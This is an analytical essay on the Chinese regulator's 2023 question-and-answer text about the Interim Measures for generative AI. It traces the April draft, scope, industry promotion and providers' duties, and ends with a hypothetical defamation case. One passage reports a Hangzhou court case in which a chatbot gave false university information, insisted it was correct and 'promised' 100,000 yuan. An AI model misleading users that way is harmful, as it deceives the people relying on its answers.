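# China's Official Q&amp;A on the 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI

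## The regulator, the Q&A form and the April 2023 draft

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published nine questions and answers (the answers) about new rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the Measures). Generative AI is software, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The Measures have 24 articles, took effect on 15 August 2023 and were China's first binding rules specifically for generative AI. In the answers, the CAC gives its reasons for the rules and explains whom they bind and what companies have to do.

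The short text is titled *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, whose last four characters mean "answering reporters' questions". Its questions cover, in order, the background to the rules, their scope, their principles, two definitions, the promotion of the industry, the standards for offering and using a service, training data, the duties of companies once a service is running, and complaints. Most of the answers repeat the Measures almost word for word, including the second, which reproduces Article 2, and the third, which reproduces Article 3. Only the first answer, on the reasons for the rules, adds much that is not in the articles.

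### The CAC and the legal rank of its rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is both a government body and a Communist Party body. Its Chinese name as a state body literally means "State Internet Information Office", and it also serves as the office of the Party's central commission for cybersecurity. Both names appear on the web page where it published the *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), with the state name above the order and the Party name in the page title.

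The CAC's main job is controlling online content. That made it the natural author of China's first rules on algorithms, according to Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Sheehan describes a method that the CAC repeats from one set of rules to the next. It gets one of its own concerns onto the Party leadership's agenda, writes a draft, often with help from scholars at institutes attached to other ministries, and has those ministries co-sign the final text. Co-signing commits the other ministries to the rules and adds their enforcement powers to the CAC's.

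Chinese national legislation has three main tiers below the constitution. The National People's Congress, the legislature, and its standing committee pass statutes. The State Council, roughly a cabinet, issues administrative regulations. Ministries and bodies of similar rank issue departmental rules, which must stay within the two tiers above them. The Measures belong to the lowest tier, since neither the legislature nor the State Council issued them. The opening article of the 2025 rules on labelling AI-made content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with other bodies in *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知*, cites the Measures in a list of "laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules". English-language commentary sometimes blurs the tiers. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, call the Measures an "administrative regulation",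 a term that in Chinese usage refers to rules issued by the State Council.

Because the Measures rank below statutes, they rely on four that are listed in Article 1: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Science and Technology Progress Law. Under Article 21, regulators look first to those statutes for penalties. A departmental rule can also be made and replaced quickly, and Sheehan notes that when Chinese regulators find a rule inadequate, they issue another. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a draft AI law, but in February 2024 Sheehan described China as still debating whether to have one.

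### Answers to reporters

Chinese regulators often publish questions and answers with a new rule. The CAC did so in 2019, when it issued rules on online audio and video with the Ministry of Culture and Tourism and the broadcasting regulator. The accompanying text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019), has six questions. The first, on the background to the rules, has nearly the same wording as the first question of 2023, and the CAC's reply is similar too. It says that the industry is growing fast, with 608 million users of online music and 759 million of online video, that this growth brings dangers such as deepfakes, and that rules have therefore become urgent. The remaining replies explain the provisions in numbered points. The 2019 set ends with a question about inspections and legal liability, while the 2023 set ends with one about complaints.

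Neither set is likely to be a transcript of a conversation, and the CAC probably wrote or at least edited both the questions and the answers. Several of the 2019 questions begin by stating the official purpose of the provisions they ask about ("in order to better implement" a given responsibility), which a reporter would be unlikely to do in conversation. The fourth answer of 2023 repeats a parenthesis from the definitions in Article 22.

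The only contrary claim comes from SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. It writes that CAC officials "joined a press conference" in mid-July 2023 to interpret the Measures, and the topics it lists match the nine questions, but it gives no names, place or exact day. The copy of the answers on the Fushun city police website starts with the first question and identifies neither an official nor a reporter, whereas the 2019 text credits an unnamed "responsible official" of the CAC. The state news agency's report on the new rules (Xinhua, 2023) also quotes an unnamed CAC official, whose remarks on false information, personal data and bias match the first answer. But the official adds that governing generative AI takes the participation of government, companies, society and internet users, which none of the nine answers says. The CAC therefore gave the press something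 beyond the answers, though it is unclear whether it did so aloud or in writing.

Xinhua's report also partly corroborates the Fushun copy, since the sentences of the first answer that appear in both agree. The answers that restate articles can be checked more closely against the Measures themselves.

Sheehan (2024) observes in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that the Party uses state media partly to explain to the public and its own members why it has acted. A published Q&A serves a similar purpose under the regulator's own name. It gives newspapers sentences they can safely print and shows companies which parts of a rule the regulator wants noticed. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) also explains its rules in other ways. Sun and Zeng mention a "detailed interpretation" of its 2019 rules on online content and an expert opinion, run on its WeChat account, on the scope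 of the Measures. These explanations are not law. The order in the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) puts only the Measures into force, so where an answer is looser than an article, the article governs.

### The rules of 2021 and 2022

The Measures were the CAC's third set of rules on algorithms in under two years, and they borrow heavily from the first two.

The first set, signed in December 2021, covers recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what a person sees next in a news feed or shopping app. Sheehan traces it to official alarm in 2017 over Toutiao, a news app that chose stories by algorithm instead of using an editor, which weakened the Party's control over the public agenda. After a 2020 magazine article showed how delivery apps pushed couriers to rush dangerously, the drafters added protections for workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. The rules also give users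 the right to turn recommendations off.

These rules also created the algorithm registry, an online database that the later rules also use. A company must file there if its algorithm has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning roughly that it could influence what many people think or get them to act together. The company must describe how it trained the algorithm and on what data, and assess the algorithm's security itself. A shortened version of the filing becomes public. According to Sheehan, some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app, and in early meetings CAC staff reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that company representatives resorted to metaphors.

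The second set, signed on 25 November 2022, covers deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio or video. Concern about deepfakes prompted the rules, and the technology company Tencent promoted the blander name. Providers must label synthetic content that could mislead people, keep "fake news" out of it and file with the registry. As written, the rules already covered most generative AI, and OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after they were signed.

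The release set off what the Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes as a nationwide fervour to build similar models. The CAC decided that its new deep synthesis rules were inadequate. Sheehan gives three reasons: labels suit faked videos better than chatbot text, the rules covered only services delivered over the internet, and their drafters did not have general-purpose models in mind. The CAC therefore started a new set of rules covering much of the same ground, with more attention to text and to how companies build their models.

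Three technical terms entered the rules because of that last concern. *Pre-training* is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of text or images. *Fine-tuning*, which the Measures call "optimisation training", is further training on a smaller, chosen set of material to suit the model to a task or correct its behaviour. *Data annotation* means attaching labels or ratings to examples so that a model can learn from them. People do much of it by hand.

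### From the April draft to the July text

The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May, as the law firm Zhong Lun, in *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》(双语)*, told its clients. The title did not yet include the word "interim", as the English version by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, shows. On 23 May, thirteen days after comments closed, an internal meeting of the CAC approved the Measures. The heads of the CAC and six other bodies signed the order on 10 July, and the CAC published it on 13 July. (Some accounts, Sun and Zeng's among them, give 10 July as the date of publication, but that is the date on the order.)

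The timetable for the Measures was short even by the CAC's standards. They took 90 days from draft to signature, compared with about four months for the rules on recommendation algorithms and about ten for those on deep synthesis. They were faster even though six other bodies had to sign them, compared with three for the recommendation rules and two for the deep synthesis rules.

| Rules | Draft (CAC alone) | Signed | In force | Signed with the CAC |
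|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | Industry and Information Technology; Public Security; Market Regulation |
| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | Industry and Information Technology; Public Security |
| Generative AI (the Measures) | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | National Development and Reform Commission; Education; Science and Technology; Industry and Information Technology; Public Security; Radio and Television |

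Between April and July the text became much easier on companies. The Kobe University scholar 川島 (Kawashima, 2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, calls this a sudden turn from a draft very strongly focused on control to rules that take more account of innovation. It is less certain who brought about the change than much of the commentary suggests.

The draft asked companies to guarantee that training data and output were true and accurate, which no developer of language models knew how to do. Sheehan reports that scholars, companies and policymakers argued publicly over the draft, through workshops, academic articles and corporate lobbying. Sun and Zeng name some of the participants: the technology companies Baidu and Xiaomi, the AI firms SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk, and research institutes attached to ministries such as the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

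The claim that this argument influenced the revised text is an inference. The law firm authors Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) state without qualification that the CAC revised the draft substantially on the basis of public feedback. Sun and Zeng write more cautiously that the input of companies and lawyers "appears" to have played a role. They add another possible influence, the lists of planned national standards, three of them on generative AI, that China's information security standards committee published between May and July. The match between what the critics asked for and what the CAC changed makes the inference reasonable, but it cannot show which comment led to which change, or whether officials had doubts of their own.

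The dates also leave it unclear when the text was settled. If the text of 23 May was already the final one, the CAC either reviewed the comments and rewrote the rules within two weeks or started before the consultation closed. If the other ministries asked for changes afterwards, there were seven weeks before the signing to make them. The order mentions the ministries' agreement but doesn't date it. Sheehan's study, published on the day of the signing, still describes the debate as open.

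The ministries' role is the most disputed point. Sun and Zeng see the CAC stepping back, with the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body, taking charge of promoting the technology. The list of signatories gives this some support, since neither the commission nor the science ministry had signed the two earlier sets of rules. But the CAC issued all three drafts alone and all three final texts with other agencies, so comparing drafts with final versions would show it stepping back in 2021 and 2022 as well. Co-signing alone is weak evidence that the ministries pushed for a softer text. The CAC's director still signed first in July 2023, and the official Xinhua quoted on the new rules was from the CAC.

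## Why the rules were made and whom they cover

### The reasons the CAC gave

In the Q&A, the CAC gave three reasons for the Measures: to carry out Xi Jinping's instructions and the Party leadership's decisions, to meet an urgent need for generative AI to develop healthily, and to put existing laws into effect.

The CAC supports the first reason by quoting one remark from Xi. It says he told a meeting of the Politburo, a group of 24 senior Party, state and military officials, that China should take the development of general AI seriously, build an environment for innovation and take care to prevent risks. State broadcaster CGTN's *China to speed up high-quality development, deepen opening-up in economic work* (2023) dates the meeting to Friday 28 April 2023. The South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* places the remark on AI in the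 official summary that Xinhua issued that day.

That was 17 days after the CAC published the April draft, so the remark cannot be why the CAC started work on the rules. It could have influenced the final text, because comments were still open and the CAC did not approve the Measures until 23 May. Heide writes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that no earlier summary of a Politburo meeting had promoted general AI. The CAC therefore had good reason to take notice while revising its restrictive draft that May, though there is no direct evidence that it changed any article because of the remark. The CAC also refers more broadly to "instructions" and "decisions", which may include earlier ones that it does not cite.

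The CAC credits the remark to Xi personally, which gives the rules stronger political backing, while the official summary, as Heide quotes it, attributes it to the meeting as a whole. The Chinese term for "general AI", 通用人工智能, is ambiguous. Translators use either "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a system that can match people at most mental tasks, or "general-purpose AI", which could describe an ordinary chatbot. The CAC does not explain which it means.

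Only the second reason mentions harm. The CAC lists the spread of false information, violations of personal information rights, data security problems, and bias and discrimination as problems that the technology has already caused. The list ends with "and other problems", but it does not name people losing control of an AI system, or the use of AI to make weapons or attack computer networks. Officials elsewhere in China were already thinking about control. In the weeks after the Politburo meeting, Beijing's city government published plans for general AI that, as Heide reports, encouraged research on "intent alignment", or getting AI systems to do what people intend. The CAC's list probably omits these risks because the agency focuses on online content and data.

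The CAC doesn't mention political speech in its second reason either, although many foreign analysts consider such speech its main concern. The closest it comes in this answer is to mention "false information" and, under the third reason, national security. It lists the banned political content only in the sixth answer.

The third reason is that the Measures implement four statutes. The April draft named three of them, all concerned with data or network security, and the final text added the Science and Technology Progress Law. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, considers the addition somewhat significant because that law exists to support innovation and the Ministry of Science and Technology is mainly responsible for it. But when the CAC explains what the four laws call for, it does not mention innovation, only regulating data processing,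 safeguarding national security and the public interest, and protecting legal rights.

Citing the law may not mean much in any case. The lawyers Jia and Long (2026), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, point out that the CAC cited it again in December 2025 in draft rules on AI that imitates human personality and interacts with people emotionally. That draft cited at least eight laws and regulations, including this one.

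Another, less discussed change to Article 1 expanded its statement of purpose. In the translation by Huang and colleagues, the April draft gives one purpose, the healthy development and standardised use of generative AI. Article 1 of the Measures keeps that purpose and adds national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations, although the same revision made the rest of the text easier on companies.

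### Services offered to the public

The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Where the state has separate rules for news publishing, film and television production or artistic work, those rules take precedence. Article 2 exempts companies, industry associations, universities, research institutes, cultural institutions and professional bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China.

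The exemption depends on what an organisation does with its system. A university laboratory training a language model is outside the Measures, and so is a bank whose staff use one to summarise documents. If the laboratory puts its model online as a chatbot for anyone to use, it becomes a provider, as a technology company would.

An organisation exempt from the Measures still has to follow other laws. Sun and Zeng note that the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis apply whether a service's customers are individuals, businesses or the public. An online image generator sold only to advertising agencies might therefore fall outside the Measures but still have to comply with the deep synthesis rules.

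Neither the Measures nor the answers define "the public", so it is uncertain whether the Measures cover a service sold only to companies. Zhong Lun raised this question in April, and the second answer does not settle it. Zhang reads the final text as exempting a wide range of products for enterprises and institutions. The expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account partly supports her reading, since according to Sun and Zeng it approves of organisations using the technology internally and supplying it to one another.

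The fourth answer gives two definitions from Article 22. Generative AI technology means models and related technologies that can generate content such as text, images, audio and video. The April draft also covered content generated by "rules", which could have included simple template-filling software, and it listed computer code among the outputs. The final list omits code but is open-ended, so a coding assistant offered to the public is probably still covered.

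A provider is any organisation or person that uses the technology to offer a generative AI service, including through a programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. If a small firm builds a public homework app on a large developer's model, the firm is clearly a provider. The developer probably is too, because it offers a generative AI service through an API, even though the public never deals with it directly.

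The draft already covered APIs. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and then also on OpenAI's board, criticised this in DigiChina's April 2023 collection of expert reactions, *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*. She thought it reasonable to hold the original developer responsible for some problems, but objected that the draft made it responsible for everything, including faults in the design of another company's app built on the model. The final text keeps APIs in the definition without dividing duties between the two companies, and this gap remained one of the main criticisms of the Measures. *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) reports calls for finer distinctions between those who build models and those who build services on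 them.

The CAC's December 2025 draft on human-like AI keeps the 2023 measures' limit to public services in almost the same words. Sun and Zeng had expected that later Chinese AI rules might drop the limit, as a model AI law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had done.

### Did the April draft cover research?

How much the exemption changed depends on what the draft covered, and commentators disagree about that. They read one sentence in Article 2 of the draft differently: 研发、利用生成式人工智能产品，面向中华人民共和国境内公众提供服务的，适用本办法. The first part refers to developing or using generative AI products and the second to providing services to the public in China, with no word for "and" or "when" between them.

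Huang and colleagues translated the two parts as separate categories, so in their version the draft applied to research, development and use as well as public services. On this reading, a university laboratory would have had to follow the rules even if nobody outside ever used its model. Toner, one of the translators, found that "ambitious and unusual", but she pointed out that all the other articles placed duties on providers of products and services and seemed to leave researchers out. Zou and Zhang also believe the draft reached beyond public services.

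Zhong Lun read the two parts together. Its English version applies the draft to the development and use of products "when they become services to the general public", and the firm concluded that the draft probably did not cover internal use or scientific research. *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI*, on Covington & Burling's privacy blog Inside Privacy, similarly described the draft as covering research into, and use of, AI that is offered to the public.

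The narrower reading is more convincing because the Chinese sentence most naturally describes a single kind of actor, and because this reading removes the conflict that Toner noticed. Some accounts also overstate what changed in the July text. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* treats the words "to the public" as an addition to the final version, but they were already in the draft.

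If the broad reading is right, the CAC exempted a whole field of research and internal use from regulation in July. If the narrow one is right, it mostly wrote down an existing limit, though that would still have helped companies. Duan and colleagues write that the exemption eased the worries of many firms that wanted to use generative AI internally, and a firm can worry about an unclear rule even if it would never have applied to them.

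On either reading, the exemption helps a company building a public chatbot less than it seems to. The Measures do not apply while the model is still in the laboratory, but once the company opens the service, Article 7 requires that the training data come from lawful sources. By then the model has already been trained on that data, so a developer that plans to launch has to consider the rules from the start. This may be why 川島 (Kawashima) describes the draft as covering everything from development to service, which in this sense is also true of the final text.

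### Encouragement and graded supervision

The third answer gives the Measures' principles, which are to treat development and security as equally important and to combine innovation with government by law. Supervision is to be "tolerant and prudent" (包容审慎), meaning roughly that regulators should give a new technology room to grow and intervene with care. It should also be classified and graded, varying with the type of service and its level of risk. According to The China Project, China already used such grading for data, algorithms and internet platforms, and the city of Shenzhen had proposed it for AI before the Measures applied it nationally.

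The CAC answers the fifth question, on how the Measures promote the industry, by first defining their scope as services. It then discusses supervision and lists four groups of supportive measures from Articles 5 and 6. Sun and Zeng count Articles 3, 5 and 6 as new provisions favourable to business. Most of the content of these articles is new, but the draft already had a short supportive article.

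| Subject | April draft | Measures | Binding effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic technology | Supports algorithms and frameworks (Article 3) | Adds chips and software platforms (Article 6) | None |
| "Secure and trusted" products | Encourages giving them priority (Article 3) | Encourages using them; adds chips and drops "priority" (Article 6) | None |
| Computing power and training data | Encourages only "secure and trusted" resources (Article 3) | Promotes shared computing power, platforms for public training data and the gradual opening of public data (Article 6) | None; names no agency, budget or date |
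| Use across industries | Supports wide application (Article 3) | Encourages new uses in every industry and cooperation between companies, universities and others (Article 5) | None |
| International work | Supports cooperation (Article 3) | Adds a part in writing international rules (Article 6) | None |
| Graded supervision | No provision | Adopts the principle (Article 3); regulators are to write rules or guidelines (Article 16) | A task for regulators, with no deadline |

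The items in Article 6 match shortages that Chinese developers faced in 2023. US export controls had cut them off from the most advanced chips, so sharing the chips already in the country mattered more, and The China Project adds that Chinese-language text was scarce online. But Articles 5 and 6 use the verbs "encourage", "support" and "promote", so a start-up that cannot get computing power has no claim under Article 6, and no official breaks the law by failing to provide it.

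Article 16 goes further by giving the responsible departments the task of drawing up graded rules. The CAC puts this slightly more firmly in its fifth answer, writing that the Measures "require" (要求) them to do so, a word that Article 16 does not use. Neither text defines the grades or explains how a regulator should assign a service to one. The only such distinction in the Measures themselves is in Article 17, which requires a security assessment and algorithm filing only for public-opinion services. The draft had required both for every service offered to the public.

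### A turn towards development?

Zhang makes the fullest case that the July text was a real change of direction. She concedes that much of it repeats existing law and leaves hard questions open, such as what counts as infringing copyright in training. But Chinese agencies and courts have wide discretion in enforcing rules like these, so an official text can matter a good deal as a signal of how to use that discretion. The Measures signaled that enforcement should be lenient and that the government wanted the industry to grow, which was useful reassurance for investors in 2023. The economy was weak, and companies were still wary after a crackdown on technology firms that had cut the firms' market value by more than a trillion dollars. On this view, it matters less that Articles 5 and 6 are not binding.

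She treats the signal as credible because the final text "appears" to be a compromise reached after hard bargaining between the CAC and other ministries, but the list of signatories is weak evidence of such bargaining. She accepts that rules labelled "interim" are a weak long-term commitment.

Other analysts put control first. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, writing about the draft for DigiChina, found it unsurprising because the CAC had issued similar rules for every kind of online content since it gained authority over the field in 2014. Those rules banned the same kinds of material and also placed liability on large companies. The China Project welcomed the added room for innovation in the revised July text but still considered control over information one of its primary goals, and Zou and Zhang find that security continues to outweigh development where content is concerned. Even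 the new uses that Article 5 encourages are supposed to generate "positive, healthy" and uplifting content.

Several of the companies' duties became lighter between April and July, so more than the tone changed. The rules eased for companies that don't offer their services to the public, and providers had to guarantee less about their models. The limits on what a chatbot may tell the public did not loosen in the same way, and those on political content hardly changed. Zhang herself writes that the Measures primarily target content moderation, and she expects lenient enforcement elsewhere, especially for large AI firms.

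Xi was still promoting both aims in April 2025. In a speech to a Politburo study session that month, summarised in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he called for better Chinese chips and software and for superiority in AI, as well as for new laws and closer monitoring of AI's risks.

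## What providers must do, and what the answers leave out

In its last four answers, the CAC moves from principles to providers' duties. Its April draft often required providers to achieve a result, such as accurate output. The July version mostly requires them to work toward that result, but it expands some duties, especially those to report to the authorities.

| Duty | April draft | Measures | In the answers |
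|---|---|---|---|
| Banned content | Output must "reflect" socialist core values; binds providers (Article 4) | Providers and users must "uphold" them (Article 4) | Sixth |
| Discrimination | Measures to prevent it; separate ban on output that discriminates by a user's race, nationality or sex (Articles 4, 12) | "Effective" measures; adds health, no longer names race; no separate ban (Article 4) | Sixth |
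| Accuracy | Output "shall be true and accurate" (Article 4) | Effective measures to improve accuracy, reliability and transparency (Article 4) | Sixth |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure its truth and accuracy (Article 7) | Effective measures to improve its quality (Article 7) | Seventh |
| Annotation | Rules, training and spot checks for human annotation (Article 8) | The same for all annotation, plus quality assessment and supervision (Article 8) | Seventh, without details |
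| Overreliance | Prevent it in all users (Article 10) | Prevent it in minors (Article 10) | Eighth |
| Labels | Follow the deep synthesis rules (Article 16) | Unchanged (Article 12) | Eighth |
| Bad output | Filter it, and retrain within three months (Article 15) | Stop it, remove it, retrain with no deadline, report it (Article 14) | Eighth, without the report |
| Misuse by users | Suspend or end service, even for unethical conduct (Article 19) | Steps from a warning to termination, for illegal conduct; keep records and report (Article 14) | Eighth |
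| Complaints | A channel for users; right to report to the authorities (Articles 13, 18) | A channel for the public with published steps and time limits; users' right to complain to the authorities (Articles 15, 18) | Ninth |

### Banned content and accuracy

The "socialist core values" in Article 4 are twelve official values, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The article bans output that incites people to subvert the state or split the country, that promotes terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred, or that is violent or obscene. In July the CAC added a ban on content that harms the national image or social stability. It also dropped a catch-all ban on content that "may upset economic order or social order", in Huang and colleagues' translation, and narrowed "false information" to "false and harmful information". So a chatbot that gets the year of a battle wrong probably isn't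 producing banned content.

The draft applied Article 4 to providing a service. The CAC added "and using", so someone who asks a chatbot for separatist slogans now breaks the Measures too. But the penalties in Article 21 are for providers, so any punishment of the user would have to come from another law. Zou and Zhang question how regulators would enforce duties that carry no direct liability.

The change on accuracy mattered more to developers. Language models generate text from statistical patterns and sometimes produce fluent falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Under the draft, a provider would have broken the rules if its model hallucinated even once. Sun and Zeng describe the July wording as a move from obligations of outcome to obligations of conduct.

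The Hangzhou Internet Court has since taken a similar approach to a private claim. Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, report that a user asked a chatbot about applying to a university and got false information about one of its campuses. The chatbot generated replies insisting that the information was correct and "promising" 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued the chatbot's provider for 9,999 yuan and lost. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) dates the ruling to December 2025.

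The court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company and that the company was liable only if it was at fault. It required strict review for content that the law bans, but for accuracy it required only conspicuous warnings and the industry's usual technical measures. The company had posted warnings and used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers. If the CAC had kept its April wording, the false answer alone would have breached the rules, but the user would still have had to prove a loss, and the court found no evidence of one.

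### Training data and annotation

Article 7 now requires providers to take effective measures to make their training data truer, more accurate, more objective and more diverse, instead of guaranteeing that it is true.

The rule on data sources changed less. The CAC removed the sentence holding providers responsible for the legitimacy of their sources, as the Library of Congress reports in *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023), but Article 7 still requires providers to use data from lawful sources. The CAC also extended this duty to foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build services. A start-up can now break the rules by building a chatbot on an unlawfully obtained model, even if it trained nothing itself.

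The April draft required that training data contain no content that infringes intellectual property rights. The Measures instead require that the provider not infringe other people's intellectual property rights, which tests the provider's conduct rather than every item in the data. As in the draft, a provider needs consent or another legal basis to use personal information.

The CAC lists these requirements in the seventh answer but leaves out the last item of Article 7, which requires providers to follow other laws and the authorities' "relevant regulatory requirements". That open-ended clause lets regulators add detailed demands later.

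The answer also mentions annotation requirements in a single sentence, but doesn't say what they are. They are among the few requirements that became stricter. A provider has to write clear and workable rules for its annotators, train and supervise them, assess the quality of their work and check samples of it. The rules must also comply with the Measures, so people who rate a model's replies on political subjects presumably have to apply the content bans in Article 4.

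### Running a service

The CAC requires providers to address overreliance only among minors. A provider has no such duty under Article 10 to an adult who talks to a chatbot all night. It must still publish whom its service is for and what it is for, and guide users towards rational and lawful use, but the CAC's eighth answer mentions only minors.

For labels, Article 12 refers to the deep synthesis rules. Zou and Zhang explain that those rules require an unobtrusive mark on generated content and a conspicuous one where the public might be confused, but do not define what counts as confusion.

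The draft would have given providers three months to prevent a recurrence of any output that broke its rules, including inaccurate output. This is hard because slightly different questions can lead a model to the same answer. The new duty, in Article 14, covers only "illegal content". Providers must stop, block and remove the content, correct the problem through retraining or similar measures (with no fixed deadline), and report the content to the authorities. Sun and Zeng understate this duty by describing it as merely stopping, blocking and removing the content.

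In its eighth answer, the CAC lists all of these steps except the report. It does mention the separate duty to report users who break the law, which is also new. The draft only told providers to cut such users off. Users gained some protection because a provider can now start with a warning and merely unethical conduct is no longer grounds for action. But Zou and Zhang point out that the Measures give users no way to appeal a provider's decision.

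### The articles the CAC passed over

In its answers, the CAC does not mention the April draft or explain why it dropped the deadline and the demand for accurate output. Companies could find the changes in a marked-up comparison by the law firm Han Kun (2023), *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比*, published the day after the Measures. The CAC also does not discuss several articles that are important to companies.

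Article 11 requires providers to protect what users type. A provider may not collect unnecessary personal information, or unlawfully keep or share records that identify a user. It must also handle people's requests to see, correct or delete their personal information. The draft banned providers from profiling users based on their inputs. The final version dropped this ban, and Sun and Zeng infer that providers have more freedom to build such profiles. The Personal Information Protection Law still limits that freedom.

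The CAC also deleted the clause that required users to give their real identities, and Article 9 now requires a service agreement with registered users. Users may still have to identify themselves, because the Cybersecurity Law, which the deleted clause relied on, remains in force, and the deep synthesis rules have their own identity check.

The CAC also leaves out the security assessment and algorithm filing, which Article 17 requires only for public-opinion services. This may be the most misleading omission, because a company could read all nine answers without learning that its chatbot might need either.

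Under Article 19, officials can inspect a service and make the provider explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its annotation rules and how its algorithms work. The provider must also give "necessary" technical and data support. Sun and Zeng read this as an explicit duty to hand over the actual data and algorithms, but the text is less definite. Inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential, a protection that the draft lacked.

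Article 20 is entirely new. If a service from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the CAC must have the relevant bodies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking. OpenAI did not accept registrations from China, but sellers on the shopping site Taobao offered ChatGPT accounts soon after its release, according to Sun and Zeng.

The CAC also does not mention penalties, though it did in its 2019 Q&A. Where existing statutes set no penalty, Article 21 lets regulators warn or publicly criticize the provider and order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. The draft had also allowed them to terminate the service and fine the provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about US$14,000).

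Sun and Zeng count this as a relaxation, but it was a small one for large companies. The dropped fine would have applied only where no statute set a penalty, and statutory penalties can be far harsher. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious violations.

### Publisher and platform at once

Article 9 contains the most disputed of the omitted provisions, which makes providers responsible as "producers of online information content". Chinese law had generally distinguished between those who make content and those who carry it. A news site is directly liable for its own articles, whereas a forum is liable for a user's post only if it knew or should have known that the post was unlawful. A chatbot company now has both sets of duties, so it must not generate banned content and must also find and remove such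 content, police its users and handle complaints.

The draft had already described providers as producers of "generated content", a new term that it did not define. The final text uses an established term from the CAC's 2019 content rules. Sun and Zeng think it fits awkwardly, because a chatbot produces nothing until a user prompts it. Zou and Zhang report objections from Chinese scholars that the double burden is too heavy for the industry to develop well, and that earlier rules, including those on deep synthesis, had kept the roles separate.

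Zou and Zhang reply that a provider is not a neutral carrier, because its pre-training and fine-tuning directly affect what the model writes. This is a good reason to give providers some responsibility for output, but not nearly all of it, and Zou and Zhang don't claim otherwise. They want users to bear more of the responsibility and propose a "safe harbour" that would exempt providers from liability under set conditions. US copyright law has one for internet companies that promptly remove infringing material after a valid notice.

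In *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任*, Tsinghua University law professor Cheng Xiao (2026) rejects that kind of protection when a chatbot damages someone's reputation. He argues that the output is the provider's own act, because the provider controls the data, annotation and algorithms behind it. But he would make the provider pay damages only if it was at fault. This answers part of the objection, because a careful company would not have to pay for every falsehood.

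Courts have not always treated providers as producers. In a copyright dispute over the Japanese superhero Ultraman, users uploaded images to train models that generated look-alikes. Liang, in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, reports that the court held the platform liable for helping with the infringement, as courts usually do with online services.

### An invented case of defamation

Suppose a stranger asks a chatbot about Chen Lan, a dentist in Chengdu, and it replies that a court jailed her for insurance fraud, though she has never been charged with anything. The Measures apply because the chatbot is open to the public. Article 4 forbids infringing a person's reputation and requires effective measures to improve accuracy. Article 9 makes the provider responsible for the reply as its producer, even though the stranger's question prompted it.

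Chen hears of the reply and complains. Article 15 covers complaints from the public, so she doesn't have to be a user, and the company must handle her complaint promptly and tell her the result. Under Article 11, she can also ask the company to correct or delete the information about her.

Once the company knows the reply is false, Article 14 probably requires it to stop the chatbot from repeating the claim, fix the model and report the matter. This is uncertain because the term "illegal content" is undefined. Sun and Zeng think the term likely refers to the content banned in the first item of Article 4, which would cover the reply only as "false and harmful information". The April draft was clearer here, since its Article 13 required providers to stop generating content that harmed a person's reputation.

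If the company ignores her, Chen can complain to the authorities. Article 18 gives that right to users, but she can become a user by typing the question into the service herself. Officials could then inspect the service under Article 19 and penalise the company under Article 21.

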